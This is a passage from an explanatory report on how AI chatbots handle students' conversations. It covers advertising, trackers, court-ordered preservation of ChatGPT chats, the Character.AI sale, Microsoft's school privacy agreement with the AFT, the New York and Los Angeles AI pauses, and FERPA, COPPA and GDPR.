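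The other four services showed no ads inside their chats in February 2026, but their stated plans differed. Anthropic described Claude as ad-free and promised to explain any change. The head of Google DeepMind said in January that there were no plans for ads in Gemini, although Adweek had reported a month earlier that Google was telling advertisers to expect them in 2026. Elon Musk had announced plans for ads in Grok in August 2025. DeepSeek said it didn't use personal data for targeted ads.

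Any of these positions could change, as OpenAI's did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024, and the company announced the ad test 20 months later. Christakis also argues that ads give companies a reason to keep conversations for longer. A company would lose money by deleting an old essay that helps it choose a profitable ad.

### Third-party trackers

A tracker is code from another company that runs inside a website or app and sends information back to that company. It may report which page a student visited and attach an identifier that also appears on other sites. If a chatbot's page address or title includes the subject of a conversation, the company could learn what a student's essay is about without seeing the text.

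*Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested whether 20 chatbots sent a user's prompt or identity to anyone else. The researchers opened a new account on each, using a name and email address they could search for later, then typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the browser's traffic.

*Tracking Conversations* looked for more than a dozen encoded versions of each item, because a website can disguise an email address before sending it. For example, it can convert the address into a hash, a string of characters that looks random but is always the same for the same address. Another company that already has the address can calculate the same hash and recognise the person. This method can show what left the browser, but not what the recipient did with it or what the chatbot company later sent from its own servers.

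Known privacy incidents include trackers exposing information from chatbots, according to Christakis's summary of Part 2 of his study (June 2026). Turning off model training wouldn't necessarily stop a tracker, because training and tracking are separate systems. Blocking trackers in the browser can help, but it doesn't stop the company from sharing data directly.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

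In 2025 a lawsuit temporarily kept OpenAI from honoring its promise to erase ChatGPT conversations that users deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to preserve evidence of what ChatGPT had written. Some of that evidence could disappear because OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

The publishers raised the problem in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang recounts in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025) that she first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. On 13 May she ordered it to preserve and separate the output data it would otherwise delete. The lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) write in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that this included data users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws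 gave them a right to erase. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider a few days later, and she refused.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains which accounts the order covered:

- **Covered:** ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most use of OpenAI's programming interface (API)
- **Exempt:** ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, and API customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data at all

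If the student had deleted her essay from a Free account in June 2025, the order would have required OpenAI to keep a copy. The order also covered the paid Plus and Pro plans, as well as Team, a paid plan for small organisations. If she had used a ChatGPT Edu account provided by her university, the normal 30-day deletion would have applied.

The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. Under the same agreement, OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It still had to keep other data from April to September 2025 that it had already set aside, as well as data from listed accounts. The April start fits the 30-day deletion period, because a chat deleted in mid-April could still have been on OpenAI's servers when the order arrived in May.

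In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the preserved data and that it would not give the data to the publishers at that time. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the lawsuit was still awaiting a major ruling in November 2026. A student who deleted a chat during those months can't assume it has been erased.

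#### Handing over 20 million conversations

The publishers also won access to a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which goes further than having chats preserved. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with their claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. A district judge still upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

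OpenAI had to remove identifying information first, though family details in an essay could still reveal who wrote it. OpenAI holds tens of billions of conversation logs. If it had 20 billion and chose the 20 million in the sample at random, each conversation would have a one in 1,000 chance of being included. Someone with 500 conversations would have about a 39% chance that at least one was in the sample (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Being in the sample doesn't mean anyone read the conversation.

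The publishers later demanded a further 108 million conversations, according to Christakis. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they also asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs. Accusations like this give any company facing a lawsuit a strong reason to keep data that it isn't sure it may delete.

#### Legal demands about one person

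A court or the police can also seek one person's conversations. Christakis describes demands for chats in divorce, employment and business disputes, as well as warrants and cases in which a company alerts the police. A student who sued her university over a plagiarism finding might have to hand over the chats in which she wrote the essay. A conversation with a chatbot doesn't have the confidentiality of one with a doctor or lawyer.

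American law gives the text of a chat some protection. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that prompts and replies count as the "contents" of communications under the Stored Communications Act, which limits when companies may disclose them. Such content generally has stronger protection from government demands than basic account details.

These cases still seem rare. TechSpot reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is surely higher, because many disputes settle and many records never become public. Still, few students are likely to face such a demand over coursework.

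### The sale of Character.AI

A privacy setting's protection also depends on who owns the company. Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. Its users' conversations could now pass to a company they did not choose.

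Forty-two state attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The service will continue and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The sale still needs the court's approval.

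The exclusion protects younger users from the transfer, but it presumably depends on Character.AI knowing which users are younger. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 when signing up might be treated as an adult, and adults' conversations are included in what the buyer gets.

Character.AI is mainly for companionship and role-play, so its chats may be more intimate than most coursework. But a failing homework app could also transfer its chats to a buyer along with the rest of the business, and small companies are more likely to fail than Google. A promise not to sell data to advertisers doesn't necessarily prevent this. If no court order requires the company to keep private chats, deleting them before a sale is safer than relying on the buyer to protect them.

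### Privacy that doesn't depend on a promise

All the settings above work only if the company does what it says and courts allow it to. The alternative is to make the conversation unreadable to the company. On 13 May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with Meta AI inside hardware designed so that Meta can't read them. Christakis argues that this design protects against several risks at once, because a company can't easily review, hand over or lose text it can't see.

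It also means the company can't step in if a conversation suggests someone is in danger. Christakis had proposed a similar "Sealed Mode" for health conversations, with limited automatic safety checks and rare, recorded access by staff. That would be a reasonable compromise for a student's essay about depression too, though the student would still have to trust the company to keep staff access rare.

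A student with a suitable computer can also run an open model on it, which keeps their drafts on the machine. These models are usually smaller and less capable than the leading chatbots, and setting one up takes some technical skill. The privacy may be worth the lower quality when a student wants comments on the structure of a very personal essay.

### Consumer and school accounts compared

A school account changes several of these stages because the school, not the student, agrees to the terms. The table compares ChatGPT's consumer plans with ChatGPT Edu, using OpenAI's October 2025 policies and Christakis's February 2026 findings. Entries that mention the contract may differ between schools.

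| Stage | Consumer account | ChatGPT Edu account |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The student decides when to delete a chat | The school's administrators control how long OpenAI keeps it |
| Memory | The student controls it in the settings | May depend on the school's settings |
| Human access | OpenAI staff and contractors may read some chats | Depends on the contract, and the school's administrators may also have access |
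| Training | On unless the student turns it off | Off by default |
| Memorised text | Possible if OpenAI trains on the chat | No route through training while it stays off |
| Advertising | Tested on Free and Go in the US from February 2026, but not on Plus or Pro | None |
| Trackers | Depend on the website, app and browser | Depend on the same things, plus any limits in the contract |
| 2025 preservation order | Covered | Exempt |
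| Deletion | Within 30 days, with legal and security exceptions | Within 30 days, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep the chat |
| Sale of the company | Depends on the company's terms and the court | Depends on the contract and the court |

ChatGPT Edu is safer than a consumer account with regard to training, advertising and the 2025 court order, but a future court order could still cover its chats. Google's and Anthropic's school accounts have their own contracts, whose terms may differ from OpenAI's. An ordinary ChatGPT account opened with a university email address is still a consumer account, because the email address doesn't create a contract with the university.

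The student may also be more concerned about her university reading her chats than about OpenAI reading them. A contractor in another country who reads about her brother's depression is unlikely to know the family, but a university administrator might meet her. Before using a school account for this essay, she should ask who at the university can open her chats and for what reasons. A temporary chat in her personal account would avoid that exposure, but the consumer terms would apply again, and a court order to preserve data can also prevent a temporary chat from being deleted.

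## School rules and contracts: the Microsoft agreement and the New York and Los Angeles pauses

How well a school account protects a student depends on the contract the school has signed. In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to binding privacy rules for its school products after negotiating with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members. That month, the two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, barred most or all of their students from using generative AI at school for a year.

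### What Microsoft agreed to

Microsoft signed the agreement on 7 September 2026 with the National Academy for AI Instruction, the AFT's training centre for teachers. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the academy began in 2025 as a $23 million partnership between the union and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies the union wants to bind therefore also fund the academy that sets the terms.

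The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is the full text of the Microsoft agreement. Under its first principle, Microsoft may not use students' or teachers' prompts, replies or files to train, benchmark or improve any AI model. The ban covers data Microsoft collected before signing and continues after the agreement ends.

The one exception is for safety and security. Microsoft may process student data to detect or prevent harms such as self-harm, grooming, bullying and hacking, and to improve the software that does this. If a pupil asked for comments on an essay about her brother's depression, Microsoft couldn't train its chatbot on the essay but could use it to improve a self-harm detector. Microsoft would have to use as little of the data as possible and delete or de-identify it afterwards.

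Microsoft also may not sell the data or use it for advertising or product development. It may use de-identified telemetry, which the agreement limits to technical and operational data, to fix and improve its products. Sparks warns that AI can often re-identify people by combining details, and gives the example of a pupil's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine. The example probably overstates the risk from telemetry, which should not include the text of essays.

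Schools control how long Microsoft keeps conversations. Once a school starts a deletion, Microsoft has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems, compared with the 30 days OpenAI normally takes to remove a deleted ChatGPT conversation. Microsoft must report a suspected data breach to the school within 72 hours.

#### What the audits cover

ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the union says the agreement requires third-party compliance audits. The agreement's audit section requires independent certificates for security, privacy and AI management. Microsoft doesn't yet have the AI management certificate, ISO 42001, and aims to get it by the end of 2027, about two-thirds of the way through the agreement's two-year term.

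These certificates cover a company's general controls. The agreement doesn't require an outside auditor to check whether Microsoft kept student data out of training. Instead, the academy can ask a senior Microsoft officer for a written statement each year. Microsoft must also keep records of how it uses the safety exception and make them available for audit, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to audit them.

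#### What happened on 1 November

According to Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, any US district can add the protections to its agreement from 1 November 2026 without renegotiating it. The agreement likewise covers schools that have "opted in", so a district that does nothing gets none of the new terms. Sparks and ABC News report a stronger commitment, that the standards would apply to Microsoft's existing school contracts from that date.

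Once a district has added the terms, it can end its contract or seek damages if Microsoft breaks them and doesn't fix the breach. Microsoft can leave the agreement with 60 days' notice, although the ban on training would still apply to data it already had.

Microsoft must also publish a plain-language guide for families and a list of common questions by 6 December 2026, 90 days after signing. Only the academy can enforce this promise. A parent who finds the guide vague or misleading can complain but has no rights under the agreement.

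### Does the agreement require accurate or fair answers?

The Microsoft agreement requires very little on accuracy. Microsoft may not knowingly design or run a system that generates materially false content, but an ordinary wrong answer doesn't break this rule as long as Microsoft has reasonable safeguards and acts when it learns of a significant problem. Microsoft must also publish its products' known limitations and tell students that answers may be incorrect. The agreement sets no maximum error rate and requires no accuracy test, so GPT-4's feedback on the Munich statistics exam, which had errors in 7% of replies, could well have met its terms.

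The duty to fix problems helps only if someone notices them. Learners in the study by Li and colleagues rarely reported a chatbot's errors, so Microsoft might not hear about a recurring error for a long time. The privacy rules also make errors harder to find, because they bar Microsoft from benchmarking its models on students' real conversations. That restriction seems justified to protect privacy, but it makes testing on published course questions more important.

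The terms on bias are stronger. Microsoft must test its tools on diverse groups of students. If a tool performs "materially worse" for students of colour, disabled students or English learners, Microsoft must disclose this and present a plan to fix it before releasing the tool. The agreement doesn't define "materially worse", and Microsoft can still release an unequal tool if it discloses the gap and presents a plan.

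Family income is missing from that list, although the same principle begins with a promise of fairness regardless of economic background. Income had the most consistent effect on explanations in the audit by Gupta and colleagues. The agreement also has no rule about gaps between regions or cultures, such as those found in the Seshat history test.

The agreement's most useful term may be the one requiring Microsoft to fund an independent, peer-reviewed study within a year of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. The academy or a university will choose the researchers, and Microsoft can't control their methods or block publication. A paired-prompt audit would suit this study well because it uses invented students and needs no private data. However, Microsoft may have replaced the model by the time a journal publishes the results.

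### An industry standard or a seal of approval?

AFT president Randi Weingarten argues that federal privacy laws "never envisioned the advent of AI", so companies must accept binding terms until lawmakers act. "Anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list," she said in a statement quoted by Sparks. A common standard would also help small districts, which have little power to bargain with Microsoft on their own.

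It can become an industry standard only if other companies sign. In mid-September 2026, they stood as follows:

- **OpenAI** was discussing safety and privacy terms with the AFT but had not signed.
- **Anthropic** was also in talks. In July it had promised to align its Claude for Teachers programme with the union's guidelines.
- **Google**, the dominant supplier of education technology to American schools, had not said whether it would offer similar protections. Weingarten had contacted the company before announcing the agreement.

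Josh Golin, who runs the children's online safety group Fairplay, told the Associated Press that the safety terms are meaningful but will be effective only if all AI companies sign. He worries more that schools will take good privacy terms as a reason to use the tools. He thinks the agreement avoids the question of whether AI belongs in classrooms at all and, if so, at what age.

The wording gives him some grounds for concern. The agreement describes the standard as "a seal of excellence", and Microsoft has promised to encourage districts to adopt it. A head teacher who sees the seal could easily assume that the product teaches well, though the agreement doesn't require it to.

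But many schools already use Microsoft's products, and their students benefit from better terms whether or not AI belongs in the classroom. Union leaders don't seem to treat the standard as approval. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York affiliate, thinks it starts to address a grave privacy concern, but he also supports the city's pause. A plain notice that the seal doesn't cover accuracy or learning would answer much of Golin's objection.

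### The pauses in New York and Los Angeles

New York City announced its pause on 2 September 2026, and Los Angeles confirmed its own later that day.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | From classes for two-year-olds to grade 8, nearly 600,000 students | All grades |
| High schools | Up to 50,000 students in five supervised pilots, plus some career courses | Included in the pause |
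| How it works | The city turns off the AI features in about 38 products, or removes products whose AI can't be turned off | Software blocks generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets |
| Main reasons | Human teaching, students' own effort, privacy and a lack of independent evidence | Time to review classroom use and safeguards |
| Next step | An advisory coalition reports in April 2027 | A committee makes recommendations by the end of the school year |

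#### New York's reasons

The NYC Mayor's Office's press release, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), emphasises that children need teachers, classmates and hard problems they work through themselves. The office's transcript of the announcement, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), adds concerns about privacy and weak evidence. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had not yet seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit.

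The UK trial of LearnLM fits his description, because Google and Eedi ran it and its youngest students were 13, the age of many American eighth-graders. Students were randomly assigned, so the result is hard to dismiss on those grounds alone. But a human tutor approved every message, so the trial doesn't support giving children a chatbot to use on their own.

Wrong and biased answers are a smaller part of the city's case. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* warns families that generative AI can produce inaccurate or biased information. Every high school student must take two 45-minute lessons on subjects that include bias and data privacy. This requirement is modest, but only about a quarter of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had heard a teacher discuss AI's accuracy.

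The policy exempts assistive technology, such as eye-tracking software that lets a disabled student type, and some tools that help English learners. None of the five high school pilots uses a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade.

#### Los Angeles

Before the pause, Los Angeles students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools if they had taken lessons in digital citizenship and read the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive. The decision to block all of these tools surprised parents and the school board, according to the headline of Boyle Heights Beat's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). By October, education experts and students had mixed views of the restrictions, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026).

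The district's own chatbot, Ed, launched in March 2024 and failed before the pause (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). The company behind it collapsed, leaving questions about what would happen to the student data it had collected. The district didn't give this as a reason for the pause, but the failure shows why a contract review should cover what happens when a supplier fails.

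#### The planned audits

Both districts plan extensive audits of their technology contracts and AI tools, with a focus on privacy, transparency and accountability, according to ABC News. New York will review every technology tool in its schools and bar any that it doesn't consider essential to learning. The city's current approval process checks only privacy and security. Samuels writes that the city still has to build the capacity to evaluate bias and teaching quality. As with the Microsoft agreement, the checks are most developed for privacy, perhaps because reading a contract is easier than testing thousands of answers.

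New York may also struggle to measure what the pause achieves, because it lacks a good baseline. City officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

#### Where the pauses stand in December

Both pauses cover the whole 2026–27 school year, so neither district is due to decide what comes next until after December 2026. Mamdani has said New York could extend or amend its policy. Pressure for pauses may grow elsewhere too. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year pause, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

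Earlier bans didn't last. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, but within months both were moving towards allowing it. Blocking AI is also harder now because companies are building it into many digital tools that schools already use, as Klein (2026) notes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

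A block on school devices can also lead students to use chatbots with worse privacy terms. In the Common Sense Media survey, about a quarter of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had switched to a personal device after encountering a school block (0.44 × 0.59 ≈ 0.26). A Los Angeles teenager who used an approved tool last year may now use a free chatbot at home, outside any school contract. The risk is probably smaller for New York's youngest pupils, who are less likely to have their own accounts. If the districts measure AI use only on school devices, they will miss this switch.

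### Three laws and three students

Microsoft's agreement adds to two American laws and one European law that already apply to schools and companies. Each law treats a student's own account differently.

#### FERPA: a teacher uploads a student's essay

Suppose a teacher pastes a 16-year-old's marked essay, with her name and her learning support plan, into the teacher's own chatbot account. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a school that receives federal education money generally needs a parent's written consent to disclose education records. These are records directly related to a student that are kept by the school or someone acting for it. Once a student turns 18 or starts university, the student gives consent instead of the parent.

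One FERPA exception lets a school share student records with a company that does work for it, if the school directly controls how the company uses and keeps them. A school contract can provide that control, but a teacher's personal account almost certainly can't. According to Sparks, Anthropic clarified in August 2026 that teachers might violate FERPA if they upload student work to Claude for Teachers without their district's approval.

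If the student pastes the same essay into her own ChatGPT account at home, the school hasn't disclosed it. FERPA restricts schools and those acting for them, so it doesn't limit what OpenAI does with her copy.

#### COPPA: an 11-year-old asks about fractions

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services that know a user is under 13. A maths app for 11-year-olds, for example, must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal data. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

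Under the amended rule, the app needs separate consent from the child's parents before passing her data to another company, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The commission said that training AI doesn't count as necessary. Her parents can therefore refuse to let the app send her fraction questions to another company for training and still let her use the app. The app also can't keep her data indefinitely.

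When a school supplies the app, the commission has long allowed the school to consent for the parents if the company uses the data only for education. Under Microsoft's agreement, the district must obtain any consent the law requires for a child or turn the product off for that child.

The 11-year-old can easily lose these protections at home. If she opens a general chatbot and enters a false birth year, the company may not know she is a child, and COPPA's rules may never apply.

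#### GDPR: a university student mentions her epilepsy

Suppose a student in Madrid asks a chatbot to improve an email about how epilepsy affects her exams. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using her personal data and sets stricter conditions for health data. The organisation responsible may collect only the data it needs, and she can ask for a copy of her data and often have it erased.

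If a student uses the university's chatbot, the university is normally the controller, which means it decides why and how to use her data. The AI company is a processor, which has to follow the university's instructions under a contract. The student would send a request about her data to the university. If she uses her own account, the company is the controller and she would write to it directly.

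GDPR protects a European student whether she uses a school account or her own, while FERPA doesn't protect an American student who uses her own account. Even under GDPR, a company can refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim.

### Why a student's own account falls outside the contract

A school's contract covers only the service the school has arranged, so a student who opens her own account has agreed to the company's standard terms instead.

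Microsoft's agreement covers products that Microsoft designs and markets mainly for education, and only when people log in under an agreement between the school and the company. A student's free Copilot account at home meets neither condition.

A school login may not be enough either, because the agreement excludes general-purpose products for office work, communication and search, even if a school has licensed them. It is unclear whether the agreement covers a general assistant such as Copilot when a student opens it with a school account. Most of the certificates that Microsoft lists are for Microsoft 365, its general office software, which adds to the uncertainty. Parents may therefore want to ask which products the district's contract covers, as well as whether the district has added the new terms.

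This would limit the standard's effect even if every company signed it, because most American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general-purpose tools.

### What universities tell students about their data

University students mostly choose their own chatbots, so written guidance matters more for them than blocks do. *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed guidelines collected from 43 universities in 12 countries between June and December 2024.

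The universities broadly recognised the risk of giving chatbots sensitive data about students, research or the institution. They relied on licensed tools, technical safeguards and individual responsibility, but their instructions varied in clarity and consistency. Teaching guidelines often linked privacy to values such as fairness and responsible learning, while IT departments' guidelines gave more concrete procedures for assessing risks and monitoring tools.

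This is a problem for students who read only the teaching guidelines. Suppose a master's student wants a chatbot to summarise her interviews with hospital patients. She can't tell from advice to use AI responsibly whether she may put the transcripts into the university's licensed chatbot, her own account or neither. A useful rule would specify the kind of data, the approved tool and the account to use. Even if the rule allowed the upload, the consent forms her participants signed might prohibit it.

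Ng and colleagues studied mostly highly ranked universities with guidelines in English, partly because top universities tend to publish fuller policies. Students elsewhere may get less help. The guidelines are also about two years old, and some universities have probably improved theirs since.

Clearer rules alone may not change much, since most students in the study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues at first ignored precautions they already knew about. A university could make the safer choice easier by putting its licensed chatbot where students already submit their work, with a short note on what they may upload.
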